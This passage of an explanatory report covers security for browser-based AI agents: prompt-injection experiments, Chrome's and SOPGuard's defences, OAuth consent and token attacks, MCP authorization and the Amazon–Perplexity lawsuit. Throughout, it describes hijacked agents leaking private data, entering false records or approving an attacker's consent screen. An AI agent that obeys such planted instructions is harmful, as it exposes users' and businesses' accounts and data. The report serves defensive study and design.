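Wang and colleagues supplied much of the missing evidence in June 2026. In their tests, an agent first handled private information on an imitation of a bank, mailbox or similar site. It then did an ordinary task on an imitation of a public site, such as Reddit, where the researchers had planted instructions to reveal that information. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. On Atlas, their results add up to 99 successful attacks in 150 runs. Comet also leaked data with each of the three models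 they tried.

### Chrome's lists of permitted sites

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for keeping websites apart. The design limits what the planning model can see and do, since an injection could hijack it. Google published it in December 2025, shortly before releasing auto browse, the Chrome feature that carries out tasks across websites.

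Each task has a list of read-only origins, where the agent can read pages but can't click or type, and a list of read-writable origins, where it can do all three. Chrome doesn't send the model content from any other origin, even when that content, such as an unrelated company's advertisement, sits in a frame on a permitted page.

When the planning model proposes using a new site, a gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The function receives no page content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly, but it acts on proposals from a model that has read the page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well the decision resists malicious input.

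A separate model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action before Chrome performs it. The critic, which draws partly on Google DeepMind's CaMeL research, receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. If the action doesn't serve the user's stated goal, the critic vetoes it and the planning model has to try something else. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

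Some attacks will be hard for the critic to catch because it has so little information about the page. For example, if the hidden paragraph gives a false new address for a real customer, the agent's action will still match the clerk's request, which was to type an address into a customer's record.

Chrome also has a fixed rule that it opens a web address written by the model only if the address is known and public. OpenAI checks links against its index for the same reason. Chrome's rule should block the attack in which an agent put the user's name into an address. Chrome also asks the user to confirm steps such as visiting a bank's site, signing in with a saved password, sending a message or making a purchase.

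For the clerk's task, the mail site would ideally be read-only and the database read-writable. The agent could then copy a new address from a message into a customer's record, but a hijacked agent couldn't write an e-mail to the attacker. Webmail may need write access, though, because the agent has to search the mailbox and open messages, and Chrome's design treats any click or typed word as write access. The agent can't easily open a message by its URL, because the URL isn't public. If Chrome makes the mail site read-writable, the origin lists no longer prevent the agent from e-mailing the customer list. The critic and the confirmation before sending would have to stop it.

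Parker writes that Chrome began with a simpler version of the design that tracks only the read-writable set. Google launched auto browse on 28 January 2026, and Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gave comparing prices across airline and hotel sites as an example of its use.

In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was tuning its defences based on real-world use. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) gave a fuller account in August. It describes the critic, the limit to relevant origins, and controls that let companies block transfers of sensitive data, but it doesn't mention a read-only list.

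Gemini may have read frames from other origins in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests because the released version doesn't restrict reading. Or the frames may have counted as relevant because the question was about the page that contained them. Google tests its defences on hostile sites it generates, but Parker gives no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the design reduces the risk.

### Labels that follow the data

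SOPGuard, a system by Wang and colleagues, tracks where each piece of data came from rather than limiting the agent to sites chosen in advance. They built it into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser.

When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text and labels it with the page's origin. When the model produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which stored items it used and applies all of their labels to the result. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses and shows a pop-up that names the origins involved and lets the user approve or deny the action.

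SOPGuard relies on the model to identify the sources of its own output. A simpler system could label all the model's output with every origin visited so far, but once the agent had visited two sites, nearly everything it typed would trigger a pop-up.

The researchers compared the models' labels with human annotators' correct labels using the Jaccard coefficient. This is the number of labels two sets share divided by the number of distinct labels across both, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse. A wrong label can let a leak through or cause a needless pop-up, so the researchers warn that SOPGuard may not suit weaker models.

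Without SOPGuard, BrowserOS running GPT-5.4 copied private data from an imitation mailbox into a hostile imitation of Google Forms in every run. It leaked mailbox data to an imitation Reddit page in 28% of runs, and in 68% when another model refined the planted text through repeated trials.

BrowserOS also moved data between sites when nobody was attacking it. The researchers asked the agent to summarize a page that contained another site's frame and write the summary into a text box on that page. The agent copied the frame's private data every time. This didn't happen when the agent visited two clean pages one after the other, so the result applies only to frames.

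SOPGuard reduced the rate of these violations to zero, both with and without an attacker. Transfers that the user approves don't count as violations, so in practice the protection depends on how carefully people read the pop-ups. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, with no significant change in how well the agent completed them. The extra model calls also cost money.

The researchers then attacked the labelling itself by planting text meant to convince the model that its output came only from the page it was writing to. Handwritten text hardly raised the violation rate, and automatically refined text raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. Wang and colleagues accept that someone may design a stronger attack.

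They also tried five detectors that look for injected text in a page, but none had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel caught every hostile Google Forms page but also flagged 44% of the clean ones.

In the clerk's task, SOPGuard would show a pop-up for every customer who has moved, because the agent copies each new address from the mail site into the database. The pop-up for an attacker's false address would name the same two origins as the pop-ups for real ones. If a hijacked agent tried to paste the customer list into an e-mail, the pop-up would show data going from the database to the mail site. An attentive clerk might notice the reversed direction, but perhaps not after approving thirty similar pop-ups.

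### Stricter rules and rules written by websites

Trail of Bits proposes a version of the same-origin policy that needs neither pop-ups nor a model's judgement. The browser keeps a list of the origins of all pages and files that have entered the conversation. While the list contains one origin, the agent can send requests only to that origin. Once it contains two or more, the agent cannot send any requests, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model's output. This would prevent most theft across sites, but the clerk's task would stop when the agent tried to open the database after reading the first e-mail.

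*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sandbox inside the browser that restricts an agent's ambient authority, the access it has simply because the user is signed in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that the sandbox enforces policies supplied by websites, so it depends on web developers to write them correctly. If the database company wrote a rule that let agents edit single records but not open the full list, the clerk's task could go ahead at much lower risk, but the shop would have to wait for the company to write that rule.

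Rules based on origins don't help when the data stays within one site. Trail of Bits sent a hostile direct message to an Instagram account and had the user's agent summarise it. The agent followed the instructions in the message and collected the names of the user's contacts or pieces of other conversations. If it had a tool for using the page, it could send them out through Instagram's chat. The clerk's mailbox has the same weakness because messages from every customer share one origin. A hidden paragraph in a message could make the agent forward one customer's complaint to a stranger without crossing any boundary that the browser recognises.

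### Signed-out browsing and separate profiles

A simpler approach, which Trail of Bits recommends as a short-term measure, is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser instance that has none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. A hostile page can still hijack the agent there, but the agent isn't signed in to any of the user's accounts.

ChatGPT Atlas has a setting that lets Agent Mode either use the user's cookies or load each page as a signed-out visitor would see it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests with the user's cookies. A signed-out agent could presumably still copy text from one page to another, but most of that text would already be public.

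Signed-out browsing works well enough for comparing air fares, but not for the clerk's task, because the agent can't open the mailbox or the database. It also doesn't protect the conversation. Trail of Bits made agents put information from the chat into a web address and open it, and this attack doesn't need any account. If the clerk had pasted part of the customer list into the chat, that part would be at risk.

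The clerk could instead create a separate browser profile, which has its own cookies and history, and sign in there only to the mail service and the database. This takes time at the start and whenever a session expires, but it keeps the agent out of the clerk's bank and personal accounts without relying on a model to judge which sites are relevant. The agent still has both accounts it would need to steal the customer list, and the profile doesn't keep those two apart.

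Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest research into isolating agents by origin, so that each one works with a single site. In the shop, one agent could read the mail and pass only a customer's name and new address to a second agent, which would update the database. If nothing could pass in the other direction, the customer list would never reach the agent that can send mail. A false address in an e-mail would still reach the database, because it would look the same as a real one.

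## Asking for consent before the agent signs in

Someone at the shop first has to give each agent access to an account. The clerk can approve access on a consent screen, take over the agent's browser to type a password, or let a password manager fill in the password after a confirmation. All three methods let the agent into the same mailbox, but what it can do there depends on the method.

| Way in | What the clerk does | What the agent can then do | How the access ends |
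|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth consent screen | Signs in to the mail service and approves a list of scopes | Whatever those scopes allow | The clerk withdraws the grant, or it expires |
| User takeover | Types the password in the agent's browser | Nearly everything the clerk can do on the site | The clerk signs out, or the session expires |
| Password manager | Confirms that the browser may use the saved password | Nearly everything the clerk can do on the site | The clerk signs out, or the session expires |

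### The OAuth flow, step by step

Suppose the agent's developer has registered its application with the mail service. The service has given the application an identifier and recorded the web address to which it may return users after they approve. Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *Back to the Future*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, set out the usual sequence, which would run like this for the clerk's mailbox:

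1. The clerk clicks a button in the agent's application to connect the mailbox. The application creates a random value, called the state, and ties it to the clerk's current session.
2. The application sends the clerk's browser to the mail service with its identifier, the scopes it wants, the return address and the state. The clerk signs in there, reads the consent screen and clicks "Allow".
3. The mail service sends the browser back to the return address with the state and a short-lived code. The application checks that the state belongs to the clerk's session.
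4. The application's server sends the code directly to the mail service.
5. The mail service replies with an access token, which the application stores under the clerk's identity.

The clerk types the password only on the mail service's own page, so neither the agent nor its developer receives it. The authorization code passes through the browser, where other software might copy it. Under the OAuth 2.1 draft, the application therefore creates a one-time secret at the start and reveals it only when exchanging the code for an access token, so a copied code is no use by itself.

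The state protects against an attacker connecting the clerk's agent to the attacker's mailbox. Without it, the attacker could start connecting his own mailbox and then get the clerk's browser to finish the process.

On the consent screen, the clerk might see the application's name and logo, the shop's e-mail address, and two permissions, "Read your messages" and "Send messages on your behalf". Some services let users untick individual permissions, while others require them to accept or refuse them all. The clerk's task needs only the first permission. If the developer asked for both and the clerk clicks "Allow", the agent could follow the hidden paragraph's instructions and e-mail the customer list to an outsider.

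The access can also last much longer than the task. An access token often expires within hours, but many services issue a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens without showing the consent screen again. If the clerk approves access so that the agent can handle one week of e-mails, the agent may still have access to the mailbox months later, unless the clerk finds the settings page and withdraws it.

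The database needs its own grant. If the database company supports OAuth, the clerk goes through the same steps there. Otherwise, an administrator may give the developer a database password or key, and the clerk never sees a consent screen for the database, even though access to it is the more dangerous half of the task.

### Passwords that the model does not see

Many websites have no OAuth access for outside applications, so an agent that uses them has to sign in as a person would. OpenAI has the agent stop at the login page and ask the user to take over. It introduced this in January 2025 with Operator, an agent with its own browser, and said that Operator took no screenshots while the user was typing, which keeps the password out of the model's input. The user can also complete a second check, such as a code sent by phone.

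With takeover, the clerk still has to trust the developer. If the agent's browser runs on the developer's servers, the password passes through those servers, and the session cookie stays there after sign-in. The clerk also has to check the login page's address, because the agent chose the page. A hijacked agent could open a fake copy of the mail service's login page and ask the clerk to sign in.

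A password manager reduces that risk because it normally offers a saved password only on the site where the user saved it. In Chrome, the agent must get the user's confirmation before Google Password Manager signs in to a site. Parker writes that the model has no direct access to the stored passwords.

Chrome enforces some of its other confirmations more strictly than others. The confirmation for sensitive sites depends on a fixed list that includes banking and medical sites. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user complete the step. The user can follow a log of the agent's work and stop it or take over at any time.

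Neither a takeover nor a password confirmation restricts the agent once it is inside the account. If the clerk is already signed in, the agent doesn't reach the login page. Office workers tend to leave their mail open all day, so these checks would rarely stop the agent in the clerk's ordinary browser. A separate browser profile makes them useful again, because the clerk has to sign in to each account there deliberately.

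### When the clerk is not at the computer

An agent that runs overnight may need access that has expired or an account that nobody has connected yet. One option is to ask the user for approval on another device. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a standard that the OpenID Foundation completed in 2021, does this without redirecting the user's browser. The application identifies the user to the service, which sends a request to that user's phone. If the user approves, the application receives a token.

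The application can attach a short message or code to the request. The same message or code appears on the phone and in the application, so the user can match the two, but this helps only if the user can see both. A clerk on a train sees a request from the shop's agent but not the e-mail that prompted it. An attacker who can trigger such requests may send them repeatedly until the clerk approves one by mistake or out of annoyance. The safer default is to let an unanswered request expire and leave the task unfinished until morning.

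Both the mail service and the database company would have to support the standard. A developer can get a similar result more simply by pausing the task and notifying the clerk, who then opens the agent's app on their phone and completes the usual OAuth flow. The notification is better without a sign-in link, because including one teaches people to approve access from links they receive.

### What valid consent needs

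To consent meaningfully to an agent's access, the clerk has to know which agent will get it, to which account, for which actions and until when. The consent screen described above identifies the account reasonably well because it displays the shop's e-mail address, though a clerk who is also signed in to a personal mailbox could still pick the wrong one.

The consent screen is less informative about which agent is requesting access. The application's name is whatever the developer registered, although some services verify the publisher. One company may also run several agents under a single registration. In that case, the user can't approve the agent that updates addresses without also approving the one that drafts marketing e-mails.

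The list of actions on a consent screen is accurate but too coarse. Permission to "send messages on your behalf" covers both replying to a customer and sending the whole customer list to a stranger. A support clerk may want the agent only to read this week's support mail and update the addresses of customers who wrote in, but few consent screens offer such specific permissions. Narrower scopes would help, if the service supports them.

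The screen typically doesn't show how long access lasts. The clerk could reasonably assume that access ends with the task, but it doesn't if the service has issued a refresh token.

Typing a password has more shortcomings as a way to give consent. The clerk knows which account the agent is entering, but the password lets the agent take any action on the site, and the login page wasn't designed to describe an agent. The developer's own application would have to show the task's limits and enforce them after the sign-in.

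The clerk may also not be entitled to consent, because the mailbox and the records belong to the shop. Workplace account systems often let an administrator decide in advance which applications employees may connect. This is sensible because the administrator can examine the scopes once, when no task is waiting on the decision.

The main danger of connecting an agent to an account is prompt injection, in which content in the account can take control of the agent. Even a perfect consent screen would omit this danger. OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* describes a label for features whose risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address, the most common being prompt injection. The label's icon is an exclamation mark in a shield, and it usually comes with guidance and a link to more detail.

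The page covers connected apps and web access in general, and uses network access for Codex as its example. The Codex settings screen explains what changes when users turn on access, what risks this may introduce and when it is appropriate. OpenAI offers labelled features as optional early access, not covered by its standard warranties, and tells users to enable them only if they understand the risk and are comfortable with it. OpenAI may remove a label once it decides safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

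The label discloses risk more openly than most consent screens, but it doesn't help a clerk much. It marks a whole feature, so it would look the same whether the clerk was connecting an empty test mailbox or one that receives every customer's mail. It also doesn't give a success rate for attacks. The administrator is probably best placed to use the label, and can decide that a labelled feature shouldn't have access to the customer database.

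### How attackers get a grant

In consent phishing, the attacker registers an application under a plausible name, such as "Mailbox Assistant", and sends people a link to the real mail service's consent screen. The victim signs in on the genuine site and approves the request, and the service issues the attacker a valid token. Two-factor authentication doesn't prevent this, because the victim completes it. Changing the password afterwards may not help, since the token doesn't depend on it, so the victim has to revoke the application's access.

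Agents make this trick easier because people who regularly connect new assistants to their accounts have less reason to be suspicious of another request, and because an agent working in a signed-in browser can click "Allow" itself. If the hidden paragraph sent the clerk's agent to a consent screen for the attacker's application and the agent clicked "Allow", the attacker would have access that continues after the agent's session ends. The browser should therefore leave consent screens to the user. Chrome's list of steps that need confirmation ends with "other consequential actions", which could include granting consent, but Chrome would have to recognise that the page is a consent screen.

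Other attacks exploit the way platforms connect accounts. In 2024, Luo and colleagues reported that 24 major platforms for smart homes, voice assistants, workflow automation and language-model plug-ins could be made to link the wrong accounts. A victim who clicked a single link could give an attacker control of their account at a connected service, or expose their private data.

Their 2025 talk looks at a newer arrangement. Many small developers now build agents, and managing OAuth tokens safely is hard, so the platforms they build on offer to do it for them. The platform runs a token manager, which keeps a record, called a connection, for each combination of tool, agent and user. The agent keeps only the connection's identifier, which isn't secret, and a key that proves which developer the agent belongs to. To read the clerk's mail, the agent either gets the token from the token manager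 or has the token manager send the request.

This keeps inexperienced developers from handling tokens, but it splits one OAuth role between two companies. The standard doesn't describe how they should coordinate, so each platform has invented its own method. Luo and colleagues found that this makes several well-known web attacks work again, though OAuth's designers had carefully guarded against them.

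The weak point is the state parameter. In the ordinary flow, the application ties it to the clerk's session and checks it when the browser returns. With a token manager, the browser returns to the platform instead, and the platform ties the state parameter to a connection, so it may have no way to check whose browser has returned.

Suppose an attacker has an account with the same agent the clerk uses. He starts connecting a mailbox and receives a link to the mail service. He sends the link to the clerk, who sees a genuine consent screen for an agent the shop already uses and approves it. Some services skip the screen if the user has approved the same application before. In either case, the token manager stores the clerk's token under the attacker's connection, and the attacker's agent can read the shop's mail.

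The defence is to check, before the connection becomes active, that the same person started and finished the process. The agent's website has to take part in the check because it holds the clerk's session. Luo and colleagues caution that such fixes are hard to get right.

They also describe attacks by a malicious agent on a legitimate agent and by a malicious tool on a legitimate tool. In the tool attack, the attacker exploits a mix-up on the platform over which tool a sign-in belongs to, and gains access to the user's account at the legitimate service. The clerk can't detect any of this from the consent screen. A shop choosing an agent platform has to ask the vendor how it ties a completed sign-in to the right user, agent and tool.

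### Whether the website agrees too

The companies that run the mailbox and the database may want more than the clerk's permission. OAuth lets them control access too, because the application has to register with them and they can block it. But an agent working in the clerk's browser doesn't need to register, and the website may not be able to tell its requests from the clerk's.

Browsers and other programs identify themselves to websites in a line of text attached to each request, but any program can copy another's line. A signature made with HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, is harder to fake. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. The operator's software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the site's name and the time. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. OpenAI adopted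 such signatures in 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which uses a browser on OpenAI's servers.

A valid signature identifies the company whose agent is visiting a website, so the website can admit, restrict or block the agent. The signature doesn't show whether the user asked for the action, because a hijacked agent's requests also carry valid signatures. Signing also suits agents on the operator's servers better than those on the user's own computer, because a private key shipped with every copy of a browser will soon be exposed. An operator also has little incentive to sign requests if it expects the website to use the signature to block its agent.

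That conflict of interest is central to the lawsuit Amazon filed against Perplexity on 4 November 2025 over the Comet browser. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, in breach of Amazon's terms. Mondaq reports that Amazon also alleged Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Amazon said the agent created security risks and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop.

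According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the suit an attempt to protect Amazon's advertising, which agents don't look at. Its legal argument was that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) describes an April 2026 appeal brief in which the company warned that platforms could otherwise use criminal statutes to block competing technology that their users choose to install.

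The main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prohibits access to a computer without authorization. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon, finding that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. On this view, a customer can't authorize an agent to enter an account if the website's owner objects. Her preliminary injunction barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

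The injunction never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold on 17 March while it considered the appeal. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the case could be seen as the user giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. He added that much depended on choosing the right analogy, as Stockopedia reports.

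On 4 August the court rejected that view and lifted the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the decision depended on how Comet's assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the agent's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal act or California's equivalent.

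The court distinguished the case from an earlier one in which the company Power Ventures had used its own systems to send messages on Facebook. It also found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing, and wrote that an injunction would impair consumer choice.

The ruling is narrower than Perplexity's slogan about users' freedom to choose their AI. The judges predicted who would probably win, based on an incomplete record, and they left open claims based on contract and tort (civil wrongs such as trespass). Cooley notes that the answer could change for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. Sending requests through the user's computer may protect the developer legally, but it does nothing for the user's security, because a hijacked Comet would reach the same account.

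On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon relies more on contract law in the new complaint and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that conflicted with what Perplexity's own servers showed.

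In the latest reported decision, the trial court dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the assistant works differently on those devices, the August reasoning may not cover it. No court has yet given a final judgment on whether Comet may shop on Amazon.

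In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Constantin also reports that, according to Meta, the agent can use credentials from secure storage without seeing them. This protects passwords from a hijacked model, but Meta still stores them, which is what Amazon objects to.

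For the shop, the contract matters more than the hacking statutes. Its agreement with the database company may forbid automated access or allow it only through an approved interface, even if the clerk has consented to the sign-in. If the agent breaks that agreement, the company could suspend the shop's account, and both the staff and the agent would lose access to the customer records.

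## Limiting what the agent's credentials allow

For the clerk's task, the agent has to read one week of support mail and change the delivery address column in the customer database. Most scopes cover one kind of action across a whole account, so a token for reading this week's mail also gives access to years of older messages.

Google publishes the list of scopes for Gmail. A developer might ask for any of these five:

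| Scope | What it allows | Effect in the clerk's task |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Viewing labels and headers, without the text of messages | The agent can't read a customer's new address |
| gmail.readonly | Viewing messages and settings | The agent can do the task, but can also read every old message |
| gmail.send | Sending mail | The task doesn't need it |
| gmail.modify | Reading, composing and sending mail | A hijacked agent can send out the customer list |
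| Full mailbox access | Reading, sending and permanently deleting mail | A hijacked agent can also erase the hostile e-mail |

Gmail's scopes cannot restrict access by date, sender or label. The closest option is a set of scopes for add-ons, which are small programs that run inside Gmail. One of these scopes lets an add-on view messages only when the user interacts with the add-on. It would suit an agent that the clerk starts by hand on each message, but not one that works through a week's mail on its own.

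Google also ranks the scopes by sensitivity and vets developers more strictly for the higher ranks. Permission to read the mailbox is in the top rank, and permission to send mail is one rank lower. That order makes sense for privacy, but permission to send is more dangerous for an agent that can already read the customer list.

Scopes for hosted databases can be just as coarse. Salesforce, which many companies use for customer records, has a scope called "api" that lets an application do almost anything the signed-in user could do through Salesforce's programming interfaces. Limiting the application to one column then requires restricting the user's permissions inside the database.

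The developer can also limit access in the tool itself, for example by restricting every mail search to the last seven days. A hijacked agent can't get around this limit through the tool. But the token still grants access to the whole mailbox, so anyone who copies it can bypass the limit.

### Ways to narrow a token

The developer can start by requesting separate read and write tokens and giving each tool only the one it needs. If the mail tool leaks its token, whoever obtains it can read mail but can't access the database. Separate tokens protect less against hijacking, because a hijacked agent can still call both tools.

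A short lifetime also protects mainly against theft. A copied token that expires after an hour is of little use the next day, but a hijacked agent can do harm within seconds. The weak point is the refresh token, which outlasts the access token. Authorization servers, the systems that issue tokens, can replace the refresh token at every use. If the old one is used again, this shows that two parties have a copy, and the server can cancel the grant.

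An OAuth extension from 2023, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, replaces bearer tokens with tokens tied to one holder. The application creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With every request, the application sends a short statement that includes the request's method, address and time, and is signed with the private key. A thief who has only the token can't produce that signature, but one who breaks into the server where the application keeps both the token and the private key probably can.

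Token exchange, an OAuth standard from 2020, covers requests that pass through a chain of services. Suppose the agent passes a job to another program, which needs its own access to the database. The program sends the authorization server two tokens, one for the clerk and one for itself, and gets back a new token that identifies the clerk as the user and the program as acting for the clerk. The new token can have narrower scopes and work at only one service. The standard also permits a token that doesn't identify the program, but then the program's requests to the database look the same as the clerk's.

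Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension from 2023, comes closest to describing a task. The application sends a structured description of what it wants to do instead of the name of a scope. One of the standard's examples is a payment of a stated sum to a stated recipient. A request to change one customer's address might look like this:

```
{ "type": "customer_record",
  "actions": ["update"],
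  "datatypes": ["delivery_address"],
  "identifier": "4817" }
```

The database company would have to define this type of request, show it to the clerk in readable form and enforce it. Even then, the agent doesn't know which records to change until it has read the mail, and by then the hidden paragraph may have influenced its choice. So the clerk would have to notice that customer 4817 never asked for a change.

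### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach mailboxes and databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server offers tools such as mail search, and the agent's application connects to it as a client. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (July 2026) sets out the current access rules, which build on OAuth 2.1.

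Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules for it apply only to servers that clients reach over the web. A server that communicates with its client through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment. An agent that can run commands on the same computer may be able to read those credentials.

Suppose the clerk's agent connects to an MCP server for the mailbox. Its first request has no token, so the server refuses it and points to the right authorization server. The MCP server should also list the scopes required for access. The agent's MCP client then sends the clerk to the authorization server for approval. The client must name the MCP server where it will use the token, both in the authorization request and when it collects the token. The MCP server must reject tokens intended for any other service.

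This protection depends on a third party, the authorization server. Clients must always name the server they want a token for, but according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the token is tied to that server only if the authorization server supports this.

An MCP server often has to call another company's service, as when a small company runs the MCP server for a mailbox at a large provider. The MCP specification forbids the server from taking a token for the mail provider from the client and passing it on, although that would be the easiest design. The server must get a separate token from the mail provider's authorization server.

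Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes several risks of letting a server pass tokens on. The provider's log may show the wrong source for requests, and the server may not be able to tell its own clients apart. Limits on each client's requests can fail. A thief with a stolen token could also use the server as a relay to take data out. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others.

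The ban leaves open how a server should get a token to act for the user elsewhere. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a blog post from May, the protocol doesn't specify a method, and companies are improvising. Token exchange is an obvious candidate, and there is an open request for it on the project's site. The July revision doesn't appear to have settled this. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six changes to authorization, none of which is a method of delegation.

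Some of those changes do prevent tokens and credentials from being sent to the wrong server. A client that uses many authorization servers must record which server it sent the user to. If the response names a different server, the client must stop before sending the authorization code. It also must not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

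An MCP server that connects clients to an outside service can also become a confused deputy if it uses one fixed identity at that service for all its clients. After the clerk has approved that identity once, the outside service may set a cookie and skip its consent screen next time. An attacker can then register his own client with the MCP server and send the clerk a link. If the clerk opens it, the browser presents the cookie, the outside service skips the consent screen, and the MCP server sends the attacker a code that he can exchange for access to the clerk's account. The MCP server must therefore get the clerk's approval for each new client before it contacts the outside service.

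The protocol encourages clients to request few scopes at first. The agent begins with permission to read, and when it first tries to change something, the server rejects the request and lists the scopes required. The client can then ask the clerk to grant them. If a hijacked agent with a read-only token tried to send mail, the clerk would see an unexpected request for permission to send and would at least have a chance to stop it.

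In two places, however, the rules let permissions grow. If the server's first refusal doesn't list any scopes, the client asks for every scope that the server advertises. That is harmless if the server advertises only a basic set, but Model Context Protocol lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. Clients should also include earlier scopes whenever they ask for a new one, so that the agent doesn't lose permissions it still needs. A permission granted for a single change may therefore still be in the agent's token days later.

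### Permissions for single records and pages

*AC4A*, published in March 2026 by Sharma and Grossman of the University of Washington, proposes a permission layer that doesn't depend on the service's scopes. The layer sits between the agent and the services it uses, and applies the same permissions whether the agent calls an API or works in a browser.

Each permission combines a resource with an action. The application's developer arranges the resources in a tree. In a calendar, a year contains months and a month contains days, so permission to read `Year(2026)::Month(June)` covers every day in June and nothing in July.

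When the agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and passes its name and arguments to a function that the application's developer wrote. The function returns the resources and actions that the call needs. For each action, AC4A subtracts the resources the user has granted from those the call needs, and it allows the call only if nothing is left. If the agent asks for events in June and July but has permission only for June, AC4A refuses the whole call because July is left over. It then shows the user the missing permission, which the user can grant or refuse.

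AC4A has no built-in definition of a month, so each application also supplies the rule for subtracting the permissions granted from those a call needs. A cautious rule may overestimate which permissions are missing. AC4A will then refuse some legitimate calls, but it won't let unauthorized ones through.

For agents that use a browser, AC4A relies on a configuration file that links parts of each page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A puts dark boxes over the parts it isn't allowed to use. Anyone can write such a file, and Sharma and Grossman made one for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help. But parts of the page that the file doesn't mention stay visible, so if the website changes its layout, private data could reappear until someone updates the file.

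The evaluation consists of two demonstrations. In one, an agent played tic-tac-toe but couldn't see or delete the record of earlier games until the user allowed it. In the other, an agent booked a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. Permission to read June's calendar didn't let the agent read July's or add an event in June. The agent could search for flights, but it needed the user's permission to book flight DL 1847 specifically, and a further permission to read the credit card.

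Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves and give no error rates, so their demonstrations don't show how often the mappings will be wrong in daily use. They regard writing and maintaining those mappings as the system's biggest practical limitation. AC4A doesn't check whether the mappings are correct, so if a function reports that a call reads only January when it also reads half of February, AC4A will let the agent see the February data too.

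AC4A's permissions also last until the user removes them. A user who lets the agent change one event on a certain day also lets it delete another event on that day. AC4A can't easily express a condition such as keeping a purchase under 200 dollars. In one mode, a language model works out the missing permissions and grants them automatically, but the researchers warn that this mode offers no security beyond a log.

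For the clerk's task, AC4A could let the agent read only seven days of mail and write only to the address field. These permissions fit the task much more closely than any Gmail scope. AC4A would not stop the agent from entering a false address it read in an e-mail, and neither would the browser controls.

### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent that uses a shop clerk's token or browser session acts as the clerk. This is easy to set up, and the agent can't open anything the clerk couldn't. But the agent's changes may appear in the database's log as the clerk's, and if the shop needs to cut off the agent quickly, it may have to lock out the clerk too.

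The shop could instead create a separate account for the agent. An administrator can then give it fewer rights than any employee has, follow its actions in the log and disable it without disturbing anyone. But if several people share the agent, its account needs enough access for all of their tasks. A junior clerk might then use the agent to read records that he can't open himself, which would make it a confused deputy again, even without a hostile e-mail.

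A token that names both the clerk and the agent avoids most of this. The database can then require that both have permission for an action, and can record both names. Every service needs software that can process such tokens, and many services don't have it.

NIST is working on guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., February 2026) proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The center wants access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it works for and log its actions under its own identity. It is considering several standards, including MCP and OAuth.

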